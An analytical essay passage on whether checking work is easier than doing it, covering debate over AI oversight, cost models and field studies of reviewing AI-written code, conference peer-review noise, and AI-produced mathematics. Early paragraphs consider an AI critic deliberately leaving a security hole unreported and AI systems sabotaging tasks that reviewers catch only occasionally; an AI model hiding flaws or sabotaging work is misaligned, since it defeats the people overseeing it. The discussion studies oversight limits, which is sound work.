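Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for work that seems clear but is not. Christiano agreed that an attacker has an advantage in software, since she can hide a problem in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he applied the premise again to the defender's search, arguing that finding a security hole is hard, while checking a correct report of one is usually easy, and AI systems can write the reports. Leike makes the same point about a language model that flags possible bugs in a large code base.

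This move shifts the defence from the cost version to the capability version. The reviewer now judges a flaw she might never have found, and the report serves as the certificate.

Another participant in the exchange objected that checking reports one by one never establishes that the code is sound. Suppose a critic reports a hole, the programmer fixes it, and they repeat this until the critic has nothing more to report. That is good evidence that the code is sound only if the critic is good at finding the remaining holes. If a program starts with five holes and the critic finds each one independently with probability 0.9, it finds all five only 59 percent of the time. A critic could also deliberately leave a hole unreported.

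Wentworth also argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

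Christiano is right that the two tasks have to meet the same standard, as the cost version requires. But a meaningful chance of detection is a weaker standard, and whether it is enough depends on the work. If reviewers catch sabotage one time in ten, they have a 96 percent chance of catching a system at least once if it sabotages 30 tasks. That helps little if the first sabotaged task does the damage.

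### Would anyone notice a counterexample?

Christiano asked for an example of software with a hole that is really hard to verify even when someone correctly reports it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed, and would struggle to recognise one even if shown it. So the fact that nobody has seen one is weak evidence that they are rare.

Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for reports that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, an attacker can also prove that a flaw is real by breaking in. He had looked at entries to a contest for writing C programs that look innocent but misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

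This is a good answer for software, because a working attack is outcome feedback and convinces people who cannot follow the reasoning. Much research offers no such demonstration. If a critic claims that a plan for training a safe AI system rests on a false assumption, the critic has no working attack to prove it, and Wentworth's worry about unnoticed cases still applies. His evidence for that worry was the unreliability of juries, which he took to show that ordinary people often cannot verify a correct objection from one side's lawyer. A commenter pointed out that juries can also go wrong for other reasons.

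### Redoing the work

Another defence of the premise is that checking can never take more work than finding, because the verifier can always redo the work. A commenter on Wentworth's argument put this in formal terms. For a yes-or-no question, the certificate can be empty and the checker can run the finder's method, so checking takes the same amount of computation as finding. This is also why every problem in P is in NP.

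For a task with one right answer, the argument works even when the verifier makes mistakes. If she gets her own answer wrong with probability ε and accepts a submission only if it matches hers, her verdict is wrong with probability at most ε, because it is right whenever her own answer is. In the notation of the cost version, K(ε) is no greater than M(ε), apart from the trivial effort of comparing two answers. Adding two numbers again is a check of this kind, and so is drawing up a complete list again.

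The argument shows only that checking takes no more effort than doing, whereas the cost version requires it to take less. The engineer who gets only a "yes" about her bridge design saves no effort if she checks it by redoing the analysis. The argument doesn't support the capability version either, because a verifier who couldn't have done the work can't redo it. The verdicts of a verifier who redoes the work are at least as accurate as her attempts, which seems to support the reliability version, but that comparison doesn't include the deduction for guessing.

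The argument fails altogether for tasks with many acceptable answers. The formula with six clauses has four solutions. A verifier who searches in the order described above finds the one with a and c true. A submission with a and b true is also correct, but it doesn't match hers. She can still check the clauses here, but often there is no such list. For example, generating a semiprime gives her no information about whether someone else's 600-digit number is one.

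An engineer who rewrites the change to the payments code has the same difficulty. Her version will differ from the AI agent's, and she has to compare what the two programs do on every possible input to learn whether the difference matters. She can use her own version instead, but then she has done the job herself. Most work people want to delegate to AI, from software to research plans, has many acceptable answers.

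### Refrigerators and contractors

The argument about NP came up again in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where Wentworth claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP. To express choosing a refrigerator as an NP problem, he would have to write a logical formula that is true exactly when a refrigerator is the best one by his long-term values, and he had no idea how to do that. If an AI system gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

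A commenter objected that this mixes two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory a problem is a formal task, such as counting the solutions of a formula. The count is probably hard to verify, but anyone can describe a slow method for computing it. No such method is known for finding the refrigerator that best fits a person's values. If someone could write a scoring rule that a computer could apply quickly, the choice would be in P, because the computer could score every model and pick the highest-scoring one.

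The commenter is right, which limits what either side can conclude from complexity theory. The buyer lacks a specification, and no amount of computing power can supply one. The example is still evidence mainly against the capability version.

The customer who outsources part of an app needs to know that the code is secure for every input. A machine-checked proof could show this, but only if someone first states formally what the code should do. Wentworth estimated that writing this specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. If so, the cost version fails for a customer who can program and wants that level of assurance, unless an AI system can write the specification and she can read it with less work than writing it would take.

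Christiano may not hold the view that Wentworth criticized. According to the comment *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views*, he does not think that verification is generally easy. As evidence, the commenter says that Christiano hires well because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at a job.

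## What review costs in software

Unlike a check in complexity theory, which is exact and uses only computation, a code review takes working time and misses some faults, which somebody has to deal with later. Software is still the best place to look for evidence on the cost version, because companies record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it was merged.

### Adding up the cost of delegating

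A programmer who gives a task to an AI system pays for it in three ways. She reviews the draft, she repairs the defects she finds, and she or someone else later deals with the defects she missed. Suppose she reviews for V minutes, a share q of the drafts are defective, and her review catches a share s of the defective ones. If a repair takes R minutes and a missed defect costs c minutes, the average cost of a delegated task is

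V + q·s·R + q·(1 − s)·c.

Now suppose she would need 60 minutes to write the code herself and 15 to review a draft. Thirty percent of drafts are defective, her review catches 70 percent of those, and each repair takes 20 minutes. The table gives the average time per task for two estimates of the time lost to a missed defect.

| Minutes per task | Missed defect costs 200 | Missed defect costs 600 |
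|---|---|---|
| Review | 15 | 15 |
| Repair of defects found (0.3 × 0.7 × 20) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Loss from defects missed (0.3 × 0.3 × c) | 18 | 54 |
| Total | 37.2 | 73.2 |

Delegating takes less total time than the 60 minutes of writing when a missed defect adds 200 minutes, and more when it adds 600. The totals are equal when a missed defect adds about 453 minutes. Her working time is the same in both cases, so a time sheet would show the same large saving. Approving every draft unread would save even more of her time, but the total would be 60 minutes per task in the first case and 180 in the second.

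Comparing these totals with 60 minutes assumes that her own code never has defects. If 5 in 100 of her own versions have a defect, and each defect takes up 600 minutes, writing the code herself takes an average of 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 90 minutes, and delegating is again faster at 73.2. The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. Here the programmer saves 40.8 minutes per task and lets through 4 more defects per 100 tasks, so delegating saves time overall if a defect takes up less than 1,020 minutes, or 17 hours. Lijo also counts the time spent writing the request and waiting for the draft, which this example leaves out.

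### How long a review should be

The total of 73.2 minutes in the second column is high partly because the review is too short. Lijo assumes the same curve of diminishing returns that Huang and colleagues use, which goes back to a 1946 US Navy report on search. Each further minute of review finds the same fraction of the remaining defects, so if 15 minutes of review catches 70 percent of defective drafts, 33 minutes catches about 93 percent. If a missed defect adds 600 minutes, a 33-minute review gives the lowest total, about 51 minutes, which is less than the 60 minutes of writing.

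On this curve, the best length of review lets through about 2 defects per 100 tasks, whether 30 percent or 10 percent of the drafts are defective. A better AI system therefore shortens the programmer's review but doesn't reduce defects in the finished code until fewer than about 2 in 100 drafts are defective, when review is no longer worth the time. To be 95 percent sure that the system has reached that point, she would have to audit about 140 drafts and find none defective. Lijo notes that the result depends on the shape of the curve, and that with other shapes the share of missed defects changes as the drafts improve.

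The programmer also has to know how often the drafts are defective. Suppose she believes 3 in 100 are defective when the true figure is 30. The best review length for 3 in 100 is about four minutes, but at the true rate a review that short misses a defect in 21 or 22 tasks out of 100, and the average cost of a task rises from 51 minutes to about 135. Her own time falls by more than half an hour per task, so she will probably think delegating is going well.

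Lijo tested this prediction with AI models reviewing financial briefs instead of people reviewing code. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in a fixed share of the briefs. The reviewer, a Claude model, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours. With those values, checking every line saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error.

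When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10 percent and above, it checked every line in every review, and no wrong figure got through.

Then Lijo told the reviewer that 3 percent of the briefs were wrong when 30 percent were. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and made none at all in 29 of its 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Under the stated time values, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from making fewer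 lookups. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment covered one model that had its costs written into its instructions, so it shows little about how human reviewers behave. Lijo also reworks an experiment on people, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, which gives a break-even defect cost of 47 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have reasoned that a wrong answer in an experiment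 would matter little to them.

### A company that doubled its output

Real companies rarely know q, s or c, but they can count changes and reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

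The study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounts for only part of that rise, and under the strictest controls the researchers attribute a gain in output of about 46 percent to it. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

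Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled this mainly by reviewing a smaller share by hand. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

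The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, although thinner review should let more defects through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The lost human reviews may also have been catching very little, or the extra defects may be of a kind that does not lead to a quick revert, such as code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say they cannot rule out more incidents or harder maintenance.

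Reverts fell as a share of pull requests, but their number per developer grew 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. In the sum above, the loss depends on how many defects the company ships, so the loss can grow even at a lower rate if the volume rises enough.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom did a lot of code review. They then surveyed a random sample of developers there who had recently commented on code. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, a response rate of 9 percent. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

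Of the respondents, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Sixty percent said they faced changes that were too large more often, and 13 percent said less often. Similarly, 47 percent said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19 percent said less often. Respondents also reported more changes that their authors could not explain or justify. One reviewer had asked an author about a piece of code and was told that the AI "just did this and I left it like that". However, descriptions lacked the necessary context less often, presumably because AI systems readily write long ones.

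Most respondents who had used AI to help them review thought it made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent). But on average, people who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that the heavy load leads people to use AI, so the correlation does not show that AI review fails. The interviewees had reached the limits of their attention, and the AI tools had not removed those limits.

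*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a smaller survey repeated after an interval, found a similar pattern in time use. In it, 82 percent of participants reported spending less time writing code. Of the six tasks surveyed, reviewing was the only one on which participants did not, on average, report spending less time. Review also takes the code author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending a change for review and submitting it. That time may shrink if an AI agent answers the reviewer's comments, but reviewers interviewed in Newman and colleagues' study described having more to do when a human author passed their comments to an agent, because they were coaching the agent through the author.

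### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

If AI-written code takes more effort to review than human-written code of the same size, estimates of review time from before 2025 are too low. The evidence suggests it does, though the effects are modest. Controlling for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging and drew about 9 percent more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. Zhong and colleagues, however, found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

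Rahman and colleagues explain the extra effort by distinguishing a change's correctness from its reviewability, meaning whether it comes with enough context, evidence and human backing for a reviewer to work efficiently. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody has explained why it is needed or tried it out. An AI system can produce a correct change with little effort but without that support, leaving the reviewer to work out whether it is correct.

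At Google, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, traced authorship as developers typed rather than relying on labels. Their data cover 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026, by the end of which AI had produced nearly 70 percent of the code of known authorship. They looked most closely at C++, which programmers use where speed matters. AI-written C++ tended to copy data unnecessarily and to spell out loops where a faster library function existed. It took more effort to review and used 5 to 8 percent more computing resources. A reviewer may approve such code because it works, and the company then pays for the inefficiency every time the code runs, but a count of reverts would miss this defect.

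In public code, counts of reviews or comments also overstate how much people checked the changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found that 61 percent had received no review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to get a review (71 against 65 percent). But people alone had reviewed only 8 percent of the reviewed AI-written ones, compared with 25 percent of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test.

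Adding an AI reviewer can increase the work for people. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used GitHub's introduction of its AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025 as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted it dealt with human contributions faster, but they also received many more contributions, and their maintainers' workload went up. Contributions from bots took longer to review and merge. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a software library, so this slowdown has little to do with code written by language models.

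### METR's trials of developer time

The best-known experiment on AI and developer time predates the current tools. In early 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

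Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to the code. So review took a fairly small share of the time, and the developers lost time partly because the drafts were often unusable, which means that q in the sum above was very high.

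The size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average. Lijo reanalyzed the same 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19 percent for a typical task and 24 percent in total hours. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. After a colleague's review, developers spent 14.9 minutes fixing changes they had made with AI and 9.7 minutes fixing those made without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

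From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less, but neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In February 2026 it concluded that AI probably saved developers more time than a year earlier, and more than its own figures suggested. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, which have improved a great deal since.

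### Reading code and running it

A reviewer can check a code change by reading it or by running tests on it, and practitioners mostly read. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), about 90 percent of respondents said they always or often verify AI-written code before using it. Of the 137 who described their methods, 78 percent said they review the code by hand and 35 percent said they write additional tests.

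Reviewers put less weight on tests when an AI system wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, 55 percent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough to approve the change, compared with 29 percent for human-written ones. Fewer relied on test coverage for AI-written changes, which is sensible if the AI system also wrote the tests, since a test built on the same misunderstanding as the code will pass. Respondents were also more likely to run AI-written code themselves and to rewrite part of it to check the logic.

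How much time tests save depends on which defects they catch. Suppose the programmer who reviews for 15 minutes and loses 600 minutes to each missed defect also spends 10 minutes writing tests, which catch half of the defective drafts. If her reading then catches 70 percent of the rest, the total time falls from 73.2 minutes to 57.1, and delegating takes less time than writing the code herself. If the tests catch only defects she would have noticed anyway, the total rises to 83.2 minutes.

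*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments that suggest which bugs reviewers miss. Each used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug, and compared tests written in advance with an AI reviewer that only read the code. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years, and the AI reviewer found all five every time. In the other two, recognising the bugs required specialist knowledge that was not in the code, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and on which company's model reviewed the code.

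The tests in these experiments targeted the exact bug, so their success proves nothing. The results show that a reader who lacks the specification can miss faults that are obvious to someone who has it. Whoever writes the test has to know the rule. Tests also cover only the inputs someone thought of, unlike a machine-checked proof. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly all users viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging it.

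### Do the studies support the cost version?

The cost version holds that the same person needs less time to judge a change than to write it at the same accuracy. None of the field studies measured this. He and colleagues measured their 20 percent delay from the first review to merging, so it includes waiting. They measured the doubled load per reviewer by counting changes and did not record how long anyone spent on each. These figures confirm the worry of Catalini and colleagues that machines can produce more than people can check, but that is a separate question from the cost version.

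The survey results on hours are more relevant to whether reviewing takes less time than writing. If a developer spends 6 to 10 hours of a working week on other people's changes, reviewing a change probably takes less time than writing one used to. But the same respondents say their reviews have become less thorough than they would like. Nobody knows what share of defects they catch, so we can't conclude from their hours that checking takes less time at an equal standard.

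METR's 2025 experiment came closer to holding both things fixed, since the same people worked with and without AI and their projects had high standards for accepting code. However, it measured the whole process, from writing the prompt to fixing the result. Reading a suggestion took much less time than writing the code, but most suggestions were not good enough, and the developers worked faster without AI. Delegating can therefore take longer than doing the work yourself, even when checking is quick.

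Outside software, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which Lijo also re-examined, provides one of the few direct comparisons of the time it takes to do a task and the time it takes to review it. Experts in various occupations took 404 minutes on average to do a professional task and 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long, to review an attempt at it. This favours the cost version, but the benchmark's calculation treats the reviews as perfect, and nobody measured how many errors the experts missed. Quick review may also save little time overall. GPT-5 drafts took under five minutes and beat the expert's own work 39 percent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 percent of tasks from scratch, using the model makes the work only 1.12 times faster. Even if no draft needed redoing, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

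A direct test would randomly assign the same engineers some changes to write and others to review in finished form. Independent experts would then look for remaining defects in both sets without knowing which was which. Lijo recommends a blind audit of this kind for any claim that AI saves time. Without one, we can say only that reviewing software changes usually takes less time than writing them by hand, and that the quality of the result is unknown but probably lower.

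Writing code now takes less of developers' time too, although monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months at the company that He and colleagues studied. This saving in time can make the cost version false where it used to be true. The programmer whose own code is right 95 times in 100 must catch 95 percent of defective changes to judge other people's work to the same standard. On the curve used above, that takes her about 37 minutes. Writing by hand takes her 60 minutes, so the cost version holds.

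Suppose she now asks an AI system for a draft, which takes her 5 minutes, and then checks it. Since 70 percent of the drafts are already sound, she needs to catch only five in six of the defective ones to reduce the share of defective code to 5 percent. On average, she spends about 22 minutes on review and 5 on repairs, which brings the total to about 32 minutes with the request. She can now produce a change to her old standard in less time than she needs to judge someone else's.

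The gap widens as the drafts improve. If fewer than 5 in 100 drafts were defective, she could match her old standard in 5 minutes by writing a request and accepting whatever came back. Catching 95 percent of the defective changes would still take her 37 minutes.

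## What review costs in science and in mathematics read by people

The software studies recorded how much reviewers did but not how often they were right. The evidence is better for scientific papers, because the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had separate committees judge the same submissions. Leike relied on the second experiment when he argued that 12 hours of reviewing is enough to assess more than 1,000 hours of writing. He reported that the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 percent of decisions about which papers to feature as talks or "spotlights". Both figures are accurate, but the original reports also give the level of agreement that guessing would have produced.

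### Two committees for the same paper

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers picked 10 percent of submissions at random and sent each one to two committees, which did not know about the duplication. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

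Two committees that each accept a share p of papers at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 2021 committees accepted 22.7 percent on average, so they would have agreed on 64.9 percent of papers by chance. They agreed on 77 percent, which is about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. That figure counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, before any committee had decided on them. Both committees would presumably have rejected many of these papers, but without them the agreement rate is 73 percent.

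| Decisions compared | Committees agreed | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, accept or reject (166 papers) | 74% | 62.5% |
| 2021, accept or reject (882 papers) | 77% | 65% |
| 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers (764) | 73% | 61% |
| 2021, feature or not (882 papers) | 94% | 94% |

The 94 percent agreement rate carries almost no information, because nearly every paper was picked by neither set of committees. One set picked 29 papers to feature and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were picked by both.

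Committees agreed much better on what to reject. In 2021, 50.6 percent of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, but only 14.9 percent of the papers that one rejected were accepted by the other. Some disagreements were close calls, and the share of split decisions falls from 23 to 16 percent if we ignore those where a committee had marked its decision as borderline. The noise is probably not limited to these two experiments. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated it from the records of another machine-learning conference, ICLR, and its simulation for 2021 gave about the same rate of disagreement as the NeurIPS experiment.

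More hours of reviewing might not remove the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper do not share. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, although they had presumably spent months on them. If there is no agreed answer to whether a paper is good enough, nobody can count errors or use the question to test the cost version.

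Agreement between committees would not show that their decisions were correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting references. As a better test, they compared review scores with the citations each paper had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to receive more citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

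Citations measure influence, and a false result can be influential. The 2021 experiment gives a little evidence about outright mistakes. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because they considered each to have a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal. These counts leave out flaws that both committees missed.

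### Reading a paper and establishing its result

A reviewer who recommends a paper has usually not tested whether its result is true. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, notes that someone who knows the field can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and one figure. To find out whether the claims hold, she has to locate the evidence for each, recover the unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the conclusion. Prose adds to the work because the reader has to reconstruct how the claims depend on each other, which the author already knows.

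An author writes a paper once, but everyone who needs to rely on it may have to check it. If a paper took 1,000 hours to produce and a thorough check takes 50, thirty groups that each check it before building on it spend 1,500 hours in total. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper. The map would work as a certificate, and would be worth the author's extra time if enough people used it.

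Reviewers also skip checks that need no expertise. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites a field report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. Cao argues that reviewers handle too many papers to verify every reference, but looking up 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes, and one reviewer could do it for all the others. Probably nobody considered it their job. Reviewers who miss a reference that does not exist may well miss an error in the analysis.

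Reanalysing the data or repeating the experiment is slower but more informative. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes judging a check by its effective cost, C = c/κ, where c is the cost of the check and κ, a number between 0 and 1, is how decisive its evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 12-hour review settles whether a result is true in one case out of twenty, and a 150-hour reanalysis settles it in nine cases out of ten. If κ is the share of cases settled, the review takes 240 hours per settled question and the reanalysis about 167, so a quicker check can take more time for each question it settles.

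Real replications have proved slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, and over about eight years it completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. The papers did not describe any of the 193 in enough detail to repeat it without further information. A laboratory that repeats an experiment is spared the ideas that failed, but it has to do the bench work again. The cost version may hold for such a result, but repeating the experiment saves much less time than the ratio of 1,000 hours to 12 suggests.

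### More papers and the same reviewers

Peer review took more than 100 million hours worldwide in 2020, according to an estimate by Aczel and colleagues that Cao cites. That is a year's full-time work for about 50,000 people. Submissions have grown quickly since then. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that Elsevier received more than 4.2 million articles in 2025, up from 3.5 million in 2024, and that submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30 percent. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century.

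Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. In one large submission system, researchers accepted 43 percent of invitations to review in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. An editor who needs three reviews now has to send about 14 invitations instead of 7. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so researchers were still agreeing to at least as many reviews as before, but requests grew faster than acceptances.

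Scientists now also have to check the output of the AI they use. In a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, which Achim cites, 46 percent of the scientists who said that AI saves them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves eight hours a week before checking and spends a quarter of them on checks saves six hours overall.

If the scientists' estimates are right, checking takes less time than doing for the tasks they choose to hand over. But such estimates can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

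In Achim's model of peer review, making research easier to produce could leave science with less verified knowledge. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor does not. The editor sees only a submission's scope, meaning how much it attempts, and decides how closely reviewers should examine it. Weak researchers need more effort than strong ones to produce an ambitious paper, so scope helps the editor tell them apart.

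Suppose a thorough review is worth ten weeks of work to any researcher, and one experiment takes a strong researcher one week and a weak researcher two weeks. If the editor reserves thorough review for papers with at least six experiments, the weak researcher won't try for it, because six would take twelve weeks. If AI then halves everyone's time, the weak researcher can produce six experiments in six weeks, so the editor has to demand eleven to deter them. Reviewers then have almost twice as much to check in each strong researcher's paper, though the science may be no better.

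In Achim's model the editor eventually has to give up some of these distinctions. Reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. They volunteer according to how much their reviews contribute to science, so they also offer less time. Beyond a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. It would not reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly.

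This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions about reviewers' motives and about checking. The main result keeps the cost of checking fixed while production gets cheaper. Achim also shows that better checking tools, or better information at the first screening, would raise the amount of verified knowledge. Some evidence supports the assumption that the editor's signals are failing. Achim cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that more sophisticated writing went with less success in later publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but with more success among human-written ones.

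The decline might be hard to notice from outside. You et al. model a conference that checks a share q of its claims decisively and judges the rest by appearances, such as small gains on a benchmark. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r), where r is the noise in those appearances relative to the real variation in value. If claims arrive four times as fast as reviewers can check them, q is one quarter. With r = 1 the correlation is still 0.8, so the conference would look healthy even with most of the checking gone. This formula applies when every score mixes both kinds of judgement. If a quarter of papers were fully checked and the rest judged only by appearances, the correlation would be 0.76.

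### The 722 manuscripts

A written proof contains all the evidence for its result, but You and colleagues note that experts may still need months to check a major one. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which cover 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that a result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. A few took longer, probably including a 199-page paper about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero.

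About 42 percent of the manuscripts came with a proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The other 420 or so had to be checked by human readers. Some mathematicians also want to read the manuscripts that have Lean proofs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he does not know the results are true until he has studied them himself.

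Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote a day after the release that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. That night she found OpenAI's proof of it too badly written to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the paper claimed about one of its components, and Astra pieced the answer together from all over the text. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, adds that his colleague Lance Fortnow got a better-written version of the same proof by asking Claude. Anyone who reads that version instead has to trust that Claude did not change the argument.

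theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". That is how editors usually screen papers, since a confused paper by a human author is often wrong. With these manuscripts the same rule could reject a correct proof.

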